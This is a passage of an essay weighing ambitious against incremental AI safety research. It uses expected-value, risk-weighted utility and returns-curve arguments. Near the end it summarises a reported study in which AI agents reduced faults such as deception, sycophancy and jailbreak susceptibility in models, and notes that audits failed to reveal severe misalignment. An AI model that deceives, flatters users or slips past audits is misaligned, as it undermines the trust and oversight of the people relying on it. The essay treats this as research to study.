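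He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. Counting some smaller benefits too, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk of AI seizing control by a couple of per cent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. If that 0.4-point cut came entirely from the 10% chance of achieving those goals, success would reduce the risk by 4 percentage points. If one unit of progress is a 0.2-point reduction in risk, ARC matches the long shot in the running example, with a 10% chance of 20 units.

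On the same scale, the safe project would cut the risk by 0.2 points with 90% probability, or 0.18 on average. To match the long shot, a dependable project with ARC's resources would have to cut the risk by about 0.44 points when it worked. These are one person's guesses, and he was recruiting staff for ARC when he published them. If the long shot's chance of success were 3% rather than 10%, it would be worth 0.12 points, less than the safe project.

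He thinks that if ARC fails, it will quite possibly find out within 6 to 12 months. Most of the people involved could then go on to something else, so a 90% chance of failure is less bad than it sounds.

Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which is the situation ARC is preparing for. In the other 70–80% of cases, the methods could work in principle, but developers may still apply them badly and lose control. Pushing those methods much harder could lower the risk considerably, and he calls this one of the main arguments against working on something like ARC. He still favors ARC's approach because he thinks the safety community undervalues this type of work.

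### Does AI safety really neglect its long shots?

Many people in the field would dispute that. Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, wrote on the forum LessWrong that he wished the median AI safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, and that jobs and funding pushed people toward less ambitious ones. He thanked those who had taken up ambitious directions that hadn't succeeded, or hadn't yet. He also thanked people whose work others could see at the time wouldn't succeed, provided it wasn't likely to do active harm.

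One commenter wished he had thanked only those whose work he was glad of *ex ante*, judging by what people knew when they started. This is the right test for anyone who believes in expected value. Neither a project's failure nor the courage it took shows whether it was a good bet, and a project that well-informed colleagues correctly give a 1% chance is usually a poor use of a career. The commenter thought ARC's work had been worth trying, but that interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall because of what its researchers could have done instead, and that its ambitious tone had made the work worse. The commenter couldn't name one ambitious direction that deserved more encouragement, and thought LessWrong readers were already too enthusiastic and credulous about new ones.

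Braun replied that he had mixed up two groups, people who give up money and credit for work they believe in and people who try to solve fundamental problems. He thought nobody minded praising the first group. The disagreement over the second was about how much more expected value ambitious work has than incremental work, and he guessed that his estimate of the gap was higher than his critic's. His examples of good bets included some interpretability, the theory of deep learning and *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what it means to be a rational agent. The critic was glad that people had once tried agent foundations but wasn't excited about encouraging more of it. Both seem to be risk-neutral, but they still disagree about almost every project.

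A grantmaker at CG, apparently the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, could quickly recall about $40 million in grants over the past year for one kind of ambitious work, using mathematics to get stronger guarantees of AI safety. The recipients knew the LessWrong literature and wanted to reduce the risk of misaligned AI. At an illustrative $300,000 per researcher per year, that would pay for about 130 people for a year. The grantmaker didn't claim that the sum was enough or that it showed whether funders discourage ambition, and said the organisation wanted to spend more.

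So AI safety's long shots do get funding, but they could still be neglected if they deserve much more, or if people who work on them give up too much. Braun expected that one independent researcher he admired could earn more than ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. He also thought ambitious proposals are very hard for funders to judge because they often lack short-term milestones. Another commenter thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate many of these proposals, and that most of those people have favourite directions of their own.

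Another objection was about who should take the advice. One commenter wrote that the median AI safety researcher is probably new to the field, and perhaps to research, and shouldn't be much more ambitious. The commenter would probably agree with Braun if Braun meant the median hour of research, weighted by experience. Experience could matter a lot in the running example, where the long shot is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 4.5%. An experienced researcher with a 10% chance should take it, and a beginner with a 3% chance shouldn't, even though they have identical values. Braun agreed that narrow projects are valuable, especially for new researchers, because they give quick feedback. He asked only that people notice when they are choosing them and why.

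### Which parts are ethics?

Few people in these debates reject the moral claim that helping twice as many people is twice as good. To conclude that we should maximize expected value, we also need a view about how to choose under uncertainty. Someone who dislikes risk for its own sake can accept that every life counts equally and still want to be fairly sure of saving some.

The rest of the argument depends on empirical facts about a particular field at a particular time: whether a researcher's contribution is small, whether returns are nearly linear over that range, and whether cautious colleagues have left good long shots untried. These conditions could hold for global poverty but not for alignment, or for one researcher but not a colleague. Wiblin, the careers interviewees and Braun's critics all dispute claims of this kind. A researcher can therefore agree with everything Tomasik says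 about the ten animals and still choose the safe project, because her chance of success on the risky one is 3%, or because 20 units of progress would lower the risk by less than nine times as much as one unit would.

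## Can an altruist reasonably prefer the surer project anyway?

Suppose every unit of progress does the same amount of good and the researcher's 10% estimate of success is accurate, but she still wants the safe project because a 90% chance of achieving nothing seems too high to her. Diminishing returns can't justify her preference, since there aren't any. She is purely risk-averse, like the coffee drinker who wants one guaranteed cup. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* implies that this attitude can be rational.

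### Giving less weight to unlikely gains

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) applies the theory to people who want to do as much good as they can. She starts from an unusual way of calculating an ordinary expected value. This method ranks the outcomes from worst to best, starts with the value of the worst, and adds each increase in value multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. Her example is a day at the beach, with a 20% chance of cold weather (worth 2), a 40% chance of warm weather (worth 3) and a 40% chance of hot weather (worth 6). The visitor is sure of 2, with an 80% chance of at least 1 more and a 40% chance of another 3. The total is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4, the same as the usual method gives.

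Buchak then replaces each of those chances with a weight. A *risk function*, r, converts probabilities into weights, and it reflects how much the person cares about the better outcomes compared with the worse ones:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here x₁ is the worst outcome, u(x) is what an outcome is worth, and P₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as x₂. The function r must be 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1, and it can't fall as p rises. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64 and a 40% chance gets 0.16, so the beach is worth only 3.12.

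With squared weights, the two projects score:

- Safe project: r(0.9) × 1 = 0.81
- Long shot: r(0.1) × 20 = 0.01 × 20 = 0.20

The researcher can therefore value all 20 units equally and still prefer the safe project. Since p² is the chance of succeeding in both of two independent tries, someone with squared weights ranks each project by the average result of the worse try.

That is fairly cautious, since it makes a coin flip for 100 units worth the same as a guaranteed 25. She would still choose the safe project if she were somewhat less cautious. If her weights are the probability raised to some power, any power above about 1.36 is enough, and at 1.36 the coin flip is worth about 39 units.

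An altruist facing diminishing returns is nearly risk-neutral when her share of the field's work is small, but this kind of caution doesn't shrink with her share. If both projects were a hundredth of the size, the scores above would shrink by the same factor, so the safe project would still score higher.

### The birdwatcher's two trips

Critics object that a person with these preferences can make a series of choices that guarantees a loss. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. On Monday she chooses between a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species and one where she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has. She thinks the migration is as likely to have started as not. On Tuesday she gets a similar choice, except that the risky reserve has 100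 new species if the migration has started and none if it hasn't.

If Sheila is even slightly risk-averse, she takes the sure option both times and sees 98 species. Taking both gambles would have guaranteed her 100.

Pettigrew defends the risk-averse altruist. If she knows on Monday that both choices are coming, she can work out that after taking the first gamble she would also take the second. She is then choosing between 98 species and 100, so she picks the gambles. If she doesn't know, she may do worse, but this can happen to people who aren't risk-averse too. Someone who maximises expected utility and changes her mind on new evidence can also accept two bets, at different times, that together are certain to lose money, and this doesn't show that she was wrong to change her mind.

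The defence shows that Sheila can be rational, but it does so by having her consider both choices together, and her caution then favours the gambles. It doesn't cover a researcher who considers one project in isolation.

Buchak allows different risk functions mainly because she thinks no way of trading off good luck against bad luck is uniquely rational. That leaves open whose attitude to risk an altruist should use, since other people live with the results. Buchak says it could be the altruist's own, that of the people the altruist is trying to help, or some objectively correct one. Since most people are somewhat risk-averse, using either of the first two will often lead to caution.

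In earlier work, Buchak proposed that anyone choosing for a stranger should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew thinks this rule applies only where someone might be harmed. For example, a traveller doesn't wrong a cautious companion by picking Bucharest, which may be wonderful and will at least be good, over Budapest, which will certainly be very good. Alignment research is harder to classify, because failing to prevent a catastrophe isn't obviously the same as causing harm.

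### Caution about how the world goes

The scores of 0.81 and 0.20 count only what the researcher herself produces. They assume what Buchak calls a *flat* status quo, in which nothing else is uncertain. Buchak acknowledges that the answer can change when the rest of the world is uncertain too. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has shown that if this background uncertainty is large enough and includes enough extreme outcomes, even a risk-avoidant person should choose the option with the higher expected value.

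The effect is large in the running example. Suppose 999 other researchers have each taken a long shot, and all the projects succeed or fail independently. If we judge by the field's total, again with squared weights, another long shot is worth about 1.95 units and a safe project about 0.90. If the other 999 had all chosen safe projects, the long shot would still be worth more, about 1.1 units to 0.9. The field's total is already uncertain, and one more project barely changes that uncertainty.

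The case for the long shot is stronger still if the only thing that matters is whether a catastrophe happens. On the scale used for Christiano's estimate of ARC's work, each unit of progress cuts the risk by 0.2 percentage points. With only two possible outcomes, the formula reduces to

REU = r(chance of avoiding catastrophe) × V

where V is the value of avoiding it. If the risk starts at 20%, the long shot makes that chance 80.4% on average and the safe project makes it 80.18%. Any risk function that rises with probability gives the larger number more weight, so no amount of caution about the world can justify the safe project here.

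Buchak reaches a related conclusion by comparing three kinds of programme that all add the same expected value. A *steady increase* programme almost certainly makes things slightly better, as malaria nets do. *Existential insurance* slightly lowers the chance of something terrible, and an *existential lottery ticket* slightly raises the chance of something wonderful. Since a risk-avoidant person cares most about the worst outcomes, she ranks insurance first, then the steady increase, then the lottery ticket. A risk-seeking person ranks them in the opposite order. Neither puts the steady programme first, which Buchak calls surprising.

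Alignment research aimed at preventing a catastrophe is insurance in this sense, even when the project will probably fail. A researcher who wants to be sure of achieving something and one who most wants to avoid disaster are both cautious, but they may choose different projects.

Risk aversion about how the world turns out doesn't automatically favour familiar, respectable work. Pettigrew compares a charity that works for a long, happy future with one that works for a painless end to humanity. He assumes that the first also makes a long, miserable future slightly more likely, because humanity might survive without being happy. In his example, each donation raises the chance of the happy future by three times as much as the chance of the miserable one, and the happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad. An expected-value maximiser would support the first charity. But on his argument,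 someone should support the second if she is roughly as risk-averse as a person who would rather see 35 new species for certain than flip a coin for 100. Pettigrew calls his probabilities very speculative, doesn't claim the argument is definitive, and discusses several ways to resist it, including rejecting Buchak's theory. He also leaves out the option of working directly to make the miserable future less likely.

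### Wanting to have made a difference

So the safe project looks better mainly when the researcher is cautious about her own contribution. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call this *difference-making risk aversion* and argue that it isn't pure benevolence, which they define as preferring one option to another exactly when it is better for the world. Thinking in terms of making a difference is usually harmless, including when she maximises the *expected* difference she makes, but it departs from benevolence when she also wants to be fairly sure that she will make one.

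They show this with a coin flip. If the agent does nothing, the world is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, making the world worth 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 25 on tails, making it worth 10 or 25. B is better for the world because both options have an even chance of 10, but B's other outcome is 25 and A's is 20. However, A guarantees that she contributes 10, while B gives her an even chance of contributing nothing. If she squares the probability of contributing 25, B's contribution is worth 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, which is less than 10, so she picks A.

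Greaves and colleagues call B's kind of advantage *stochastic dominance*, meaning that B gives at least as good a chance as A of reaching any level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. They think anyone who cares purely about the world must respect this. It is hard to see how she could defend picking A to someone who has to live in the resulting world.

In a second case, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe option, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to half a life, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The two risky options are linked so that exactly one of them will work. Each safe option is worth 1.5 lives. With squared weights, each person values his risky option at only 1, so both choose the safe option, for a total of 3. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved 4 lives for certain.

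Well-meaning people can also fail together because they misunderstand each other or disagree about the facts. Greaves and colleagues blame the misunderstanding or disagreement in those cases, but Rio and Renzo agree on everything and could talk to each other, so only their preferences are at fault. Greaves and colleagues concede that the argument isn't conclusive, since someone could insist that benevolent people are sometimes bound to defeat their own cause.

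They also consider a more sympathetic explanation, that people want their lives to be meaningful. If someone donates to a malaria charity and children survive, she has done something with her life, whereas years spent trying to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen may feel wasted. That desire is understandable, but if the meaning is supposed to come from helping others, it is odd to get it by choosing an option that helps them less. A researcher can still decide that she wants this for herself, as she might want a pleasant office or a shorter commute, and admit that others lose something by it.

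### A thousand cautious researchers

If 1,000 researchers, a field of about AI safety's size, each choose the safe project, about 900 succeed and the total is about 900 units. If each takes an independent long shot instead, about 100 succeed and the total is about 2,000 units, more than twice as much. The standard deviation of one long shot is 6 units, so the standard deviation of the total is 6 × √1,000, or about 190 units.

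The long shots would produce less than 900 units only if fewer than 45 of them succeeded, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. If all the researchers played safe to avoid failing, about 100 of them would finish with nothing instead of about 900, but the world would almost certainly have less progress, and probably less than half as much.

Much smaller groups can face the same problem. Suppose a team uses squared weights but applies them to its joint total rather than to each member's contribution. A team of six would still prefer six safe projects to six long shots, by 5.03 to 4.66. With seven people, the long shots lead by 5.91 to 5.90, and their lead grows as the team gets larger. A research manager as cautious as the researcher in the example could therefore reasonably ask a team of twenty to take long shots that none of its members would choose alone.

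All of this depends on the projects succeeding or failing independently, because projects that rest on the same mistaken assumption can fail together. It also assumes that the researchers are willing to be judged as a group. Greaves and colleagues point out that people avoid this problem if they are averse to risk in the difference they make *together*. They then ask why the group should include only those few people rather than everyone. If it included everyone, its members would simply care about how the world goes.

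### What happens to speculative causes

In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy of the think tank Rethink Priorities estimates how much these attitudes matter for charitable giving. She compares charities for global health and animal welfare with two kinds of project to reduce existential risk. The "conservative" kind is more likely to have an effect and less likely to backfire, while the "risky" kind has a larger effect on average. The table gives some results, assuming the existential-risk projects' effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

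| Where the money goes | Risk-neutral | Averse to making no difference | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative existential-risk project | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Scores are powers of ten for each $1,000 spent, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of good. A negative score means worse than doing nothing. Scores are best compared within a column.)

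Moderate aversion to making no difference moves the risky project from first place to last, but aversion to the worst outcomes leaves it first. Combining aversion to the worst outcomes with a strong dislike of unknown odds puts the risky project last and the conservative project first. The scores go negative because these projects might backfire. Neither project in the running example can backfire, so neither could score below zero.

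Many of the inputs are guesses, and Duffy calls the models works in progress. The model also covers only small donations made at a single point in time and leaves out diminishing returns. The direction of the changes is more informative than their exact size.

A dislike of unknown odds could also affect the researcher's choice, because her 10% is partly a guess. Suppose the true chance could be anywhere from 3% to 17%, so the long shot is worth between 0.6 and 3.4 units. One common model of ambiguity aversion values it at a weighted average of those extremes. Under that model, she prefers the safe project only if she puts at least 89% of the weight on the pessimistic end. Greaves and colleagues show that when people apply this attitude only to their own contributions, the group can also be sure to end up worse off.

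Duffy gives a test for how much aversion to making no difference is enough to rule out existential-risk work. In it, a person chooses between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble if the chance is above 1%. On Duffy's figures, someone who demands a chance of at least 3% shouldn't donate to any of the existential-risk projects in the model.

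If a researcher's weights are a power of the probability, she prefers the safe project to the long shot only if she would demand about 3.4% in that test. Anyone that cautious is also too cautious to fund any of the existential-risk projects that Duffy modelled. To be consistent, she would give up AI safety and distribute malaria nets instead.

She could avoid this by counting research progress itself as the difference she makes, even if it never prevents a catastrophe. Duffy's model credits an existential-risk project only for averting a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, though Duffy allows that the right standard may be less strict, so that contributing to a series of projects could count too. But if she wants to avert the catastrophe herself, the safe project is less than half as likely to do it, even though it will very probably produce a result. Its chance of averting the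 catastrophe is 0.18%, compared with 0.4% for the long shot.

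## Is each further step of alignment progress worth less, or more, than the last?

The figures of 0.18% and 0.4% are based on the assumption that every unit of alignment progress cuts the risk of catastrophe by the same 0.2 percentage points. If each unit cuts it by less than the one before, the long shot's advantage shrinks or disappears, and if each cuts it by more, the advantage grows. As before, the long shot is the better bet only if 20 units cut the risk by more than nine times as much as one unit does.

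### Four curves

Most arguments about returns to safety research are based on one of four assumed curves for V(x), where x is the field's total progress and V(x) is the value of that progress.

| Curve | Formula | What one more unit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | V = k × x | Always k |
| Logarithmic | V = k × ln(x) | About k/x, so half as much once the total has doubled |
| S-shaped (logistic) | V = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L = L₀ + c × x | Most at even odds, very little near 0% or 100% |
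| Threshold | V = 0 below D, 1 from D onwards | Nothing, except for the unit that reaches D |

In the last two rows, V is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, L is the *log-odds* of avoiding it (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and L₀ is the starting log-odds. Even odds give a log-odds of 0, and an 88% chance gives 2. Some of the arguments concern effort, such as researcher-years, rather than results. To place the two projects on those curves, we can treat a unit as the amount of ordinary work that a result saves the rest of the field.

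Tomasik and Christiano both started from the straight line, but only for a donor whose share of the total is small.

The logarithmic curve has the most developed theory behind it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for any area with many dissimilar, one-off problems. He assumes that some problems are thousands of times harder than others, and that the hard ones aren't noticeably more valuable than the easy ones. If people solve the easiest first, they might work through a batch that takes about 10 researcher-years per problem, then a similar number of problems at about 100 each, then another batch at 1,000. Each batch does about as much good as the last but takes ten times as much work, so every doubling of total effort adds roughly the same benefit.

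Nicholas Rescher had inferred the same logarithmic curve in 1978 from the history of science, in which first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States followed a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear whether a shrinking supply of easy discoveries fully explains it. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew logarithmically with the total number in mature fields but as its square root in young ones. Doubling the contributors to a young field would therefore give about 1.4 times as many first-rate ones. AI safety is young, so its returns may be falling more slowly than a logarithmic curve implies.

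Cotton-Barratt assumes that no discovery is much larger than the next biggest, because a giant one would make progress jump. The law therefore leaves out the case that matters most to someone considering a long shot. He recommends treating a field that might contain a giant discovery as one problem of unknown difficulty.

In an online discussion of how much good an AI safety career does, one commenter applied the same idea to the risk of catastrophe, suggesting that each doubling of the field's cumulative, quality-adjusted effort might cut the remaining risk by 5% to 10%. Another commenter doubted that anyone could work out the shape of the curve. In this commenter's example, a researcher 100 times better than everyone else couldn't make AI safe alone, but an organisation of such researchers might, in which case returns would rise for a long way before they fell.

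Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued for the S-shaped curve in his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. One character hopes that good advice could raise a drone company's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%, even though its boss ignores security. Coral, a security expert, replies that advice multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. It might improve odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, but both chances round to 0.0%. If the company had started at 15%, the same fivefold improvement in its odds would have taken it to about 47%.

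The threshold curve suits anyone who thinks alignment research reduces risk only once it is mature, which the interpretability researcher who rejected the portfolio analogy suggested might be true. People choose different curves partly because they disagree about whether incremental results add up to a solution. Cotton-Barratt explains that they might not, because a research question may split into smaller ones, with nearly all the difficulty in one of them, so answering the others helps very little.

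### Small steps and large ones

On any smooth curve, a small enough step is close to a straight line. If the field has made x units of progress and a project adds d more, then

V(x + d) ≈ V(x) + V′(x) × d + ½ × V″(x) × d²

Here V′(x) is the slope of the curve and V″(x) measures how sharply it bends. When d is small, the last term is negligible and the project's expected value is the slope multiplied by the expected number of units. The slope is the same for both projects, so it cancels, and the comparison is again 0.9 expected units against 2.

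The bend matters more for big successes because it depends on the square of d. When the long shot succeeds, its slope term is 20 times the safe project's, but its bend term is 400 times as large. That is why, on the logarithmic curve, a 20-unit success lost almost nothing when the field already had 1,000 units of progress, but nearly half its value when the field had only 10.

Christiano's estimate for ARC is a useful test because its steps are moderate in size. He puts the risk at about 20%. On the scale used earlier, one unit lowers it to 19.8%, which adds roughly 0.0125 to the log-odds of avoiding catastrophe. If every unit adds that much, a 20-unit success lowers the risk to 16.3%, compared with 16% on the straight-line assumption. The long shot's expected value then falls from 0.4 to 0.37 percentage points, which is still about twice the safe project's 0.18. Uncertainty about ARC's 10%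 chance of success matters far more than the shape of the curve.

### Pessimists have more reason to gamble

With larger steps, the researcher's view of humanity's current chances can change her choice. Suppose each unit adds 0.1 to the log-odds, so that if they work, the safe project adds 0.1 and the long shot adds 2. The table gives the average gain from each project and the chance of success the long shot needs to match the safe project.

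| Chance of a good outcome now | Safe project adds | Long shot adds | Long shot's break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 points | 0.59 points | 1.6% |
| 12% | 1.0 points | 3.8 points | 2.6% |
| 50% | 2.2 points | 3.8 points | 5.9% |
| 88% | 0.9 points | 1.0 points | 9.0% |
| 99% | 0.085 points | 0.086 points | 9.8% |

(On the straight line, the break-even chance was 4.5% everywhere.)

When the odds are 12%, the long shot has a 10% chance of raising them to 50%, a gain of 38 points, while the safe project has a 90% chance of adding 1.1 points. When the odds are 88%, only 12 points are left to gain. A successful long shot then adds 10 points instead of 38, while the safe project is worth nearly as much as it was at 12%.

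The pessimist therefore has more reason to gamble than the optimist, and she can overestimate her idea's chances by more and still be right to try it. If a researcher thinks her idea has a 10% chance of success and it really has 5%, the long shot is still the better choice at 12% but the worse one at 50% or 88%. But however bleak the outlook, the long shot is never worth more than about 6.8 times as much as the safe project on these numbers, so even a pessimist shouldn't take it if its chance of success is below about 1.5%.

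Pessimists about AI risk can be more willing to gamble on research while expecting less from it. One reader of Yudkowsky's work imagined a breakthrough that an optimist thinks cuts the risk from 20% to 10% and a pessimist thinks cuts it from 99% to 98%. The optimist sees ten times the benefit, although both think the odds of survival have roughly doubled. Pessimism makes every project look less useful, especially the safe ones.

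Log-odds are a convenient measure of how big a step is, but a poor thing to maximise. Another reader gave the example of a lottery that leaves humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, with equal probability. The overall chance is 0.55%, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives only about 0.3%, so someone maximising expected log-odds would choose the guaranteed 0.5% and make survival less likely.

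*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* gives pessimists a practical version of this advice. In card games, an out is a card that would still win the hand. A pessimist might spend most of her time looking for outs, such as alignment strategies that could work or exceptional researchers. She has to find a real out before she can play for it. Many desperate plans wouldn't be real outs, and a bad outlook doesn't make an idea with a 0.1% chance of working worth pursuing.

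The contrast between optimists and pessimists depends on the size of the steps, and 0.1 per unit is probably far too large. If 1,000 researchers each completed a safe project with a 90% chance of adding 0.1, together they would add about 90 to the log-odds, making success practically certain. With steps a tenth of that size, the long shot is worth 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as the safe project at every starting point. An ordinary researcher's optimism or pessimism should then hardly affect her choice, though the field as a whole could still move far along the curve.

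### Not knowing where the threshold is

Suppose progress follows the threshold curve, so that alignment needs D more units and anything less is worth nothing. If D is 1, the safe project has a 90% chance of reaching the threshold and the long shot has a 10% chance. If D is 15, the safe project achieves nothing by itself, but the long shot still has a 10% chance. If D is 50, neither project would be enough.

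Nobody knows D, and Cotton-Barratt points out that for problems of this kind, uncertainty about the threshold turns the jump into a gradual rise. Suppose D is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. Each unit of progress then has a 1% chance of being the one that reaches the threshold, so expected value is linear again. The safe project is worth 0.9 × 1% = 0.9 percentage points and the long shot 0.1 × 20% = 2 points, the same ratio as at the start.

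This works only if the range of possible thresholds is wider than the jump. If D is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9, a successful long shot wastes at least 11 of its 20 units, and the two projects tie at 10%. If D could be anything from 11 to 110, the safe project is worth nothing by itself and the long shot is worth 1 point. Uncertainty about what other researchers will achieve has the same smoothing effect, because the value of her project depends on how far short of the threshold they will leave the field.

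Giving every unit an equal chance makes sense when the researcher knows roughly how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt is interested in problems where people don't know even that, so that they wouldn't put more than about 30% on the difficulty falling within any given tenfold range. For those he suggests giving each doubling of effort, rather than each unit, the same chance of containing the threshold. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

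ln(z/A) / ln(B/A)

where A is the least effort that could plausibly be enough and B is the most. If A is 1,000 researcher-years and B is a million, each doubling has about a 10% chance of solving the problem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* happens to use the same 10% per doubling as its baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten more doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10%.

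An extra researcher-year adds 1/(z × ln(B/A)) to the chance of success, which halves each time z doubles. If all the work so far has failed, the easy possibilities are ruled out, and the next year's chance of success is somewhat higher, at 1/(z × ln(B/z)). A single problem with a hidden threshold can therefore produce the same logarithmic returns as a field of many separate problems.

If a researcher has a best guess at D and thinks values further from it are less likely, the curve is S-shaped instead. A reader replying to Yudkowsky derived the logistic version. If research quality has to pass a threshold and uncertainty about that quality follows a logistic distribution, each unit of improvement adds the same amount to the log-odds of passing, wherever the threshold is.

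Cotton-Barratt gives several reasons why these smooth curves can mislead. The problem may be impossible. People may know a slow, reliable route to a solution, which concentrates some of the probability of success at that route's cost. And they can often tell that success isn't close. For example, nobody thinks spending another $100 on fusion power today would produce a working reactor today. Work done now can still be valuable when immediate success is unlikely, because it can bring the eventual solution forward.

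### A growing field and a shrinking deadline

The most obvious reason to expect diminishing returns is that more people are working on the problem. One count put the technical staff of AI safety organisations at about 600 in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, with a fitted growth rate of 21% a year. A researcher in the field objected that the count misses a lot of safety work at universities and elsewhere. If the total work done so far is also growing at about 21% a year, it doubles about every 3.6 years. On the logarithmic curve, each doubling halves the value of a further unit of work, so the field needs ever more people to keep advancing at the same speed.

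Publications have grown much faster than staff. AI conferences accepted more than 100 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, according to another count, whereas 21% annual growth would have raised the number of staff less than fourfold. Researchers outside the safety organisations probably account for much of the difference. Neither count is good evidence about the curve, because Rescher's method requires counting first-rate discoveries, not people or papers.

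Growth by itself doesn't favour the safe project, because on the logarithmic curve a larger total lowers the value of both projects by nearly the same factor.

A nearer deadline has the opposite effect, because less work will be done in total. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that, using guesses from colleagues at his institute. The median guess was that early arrival was about a fifth as likely as later arrival, but that the problem would receive only a tenth as much work if AI came early. After also accounting for the fact that researchers can see more clearly what would be useful soon, he estimated that extra work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival.

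That result reversed when he assumed that work done today attracts more work later. Effort aimed at late arrival was then about 50% more valuable than effort aimed at early arrival. Guesses of how much more work the late case would receive ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times.

A short deadline raises the value of both projects, but it can change which one is better. A long shot that needs ten years is worthless if AI arrives in five. A short deadline also lowers the chance of a good outcome, and on the S-shaped curve a lower chance favours long shots that can still finish in time.

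### When a machine can do the safe project

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that AI agents had done a kind of incremental alignment research cheaply and fairly well. In the full study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each for about half an hour on a single chip and built on whatever scored best.

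Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's results and perfect results on several benchmarks. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

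The comparison gives the agents an advantage. The humans couldn't test and revise their proposals, while each winning automated method was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the human figure is the average of six proposals, and the best automated method did only about 20% better than the best of those.

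Chen and colleagues propose a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. They don't argue that human incremental work has lost its value. To conclude that a human's safe project is worth less, one also has to assume that agents would otherwise have done the same project. If there is an even chance that they would have done it just as soon, the safe project's marginal contribution falls from 0.9 units to 0.45. The long shot's break-even chance also halves, from 4.5% to 2.25% on the straight line and from 9% to 4.5% for the optimist at 88%.

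Whether that assumption holds depends on what the safe project is. Agents may well be the first to find a better training method for a fault that already has good benchmarks. But automation could make a better test for one kind of deceptive behaviour, the original example of one unit, *more* valuable, because agents have nothing to optimise until someone has built the test. The agents also relied heavily on published human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a technique from the literature, and in a single trial without the initial literature review the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

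Humans may not keep their advantage on long shots either. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had agents work on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. If agents also get good at ambitious research, the human advantage will depend on how hard a problem is to score rather than how risky it is.

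One result in the August study does look like diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times less efficient. That is only 7 points higher, although the full training presumably had other aims too.

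Better audit results may also be a poor guide to progress on catastrophic risk. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment as severe as it later found. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder faults to appear only when models work on their own for days, so each test would take many long runs instead of half an hour. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than the models' abilities, even if automated researchers did the work.

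## What happens when many researchers take the same long shot?

Christiano soon found a problem with his first thought, that an altruist who supplies a tiny part of a cause's money should invest risk-neutrally. People who get richer tend to give proportionally more, so if the average investor does 10% better, a charity can expect about 10% more in donations. An altruist whose investments rise and fall with everyone else's therefore has the most to give when the charity already has plenty, and the least when markets crash and the charity needs money most. This is true however many donors the cause has.

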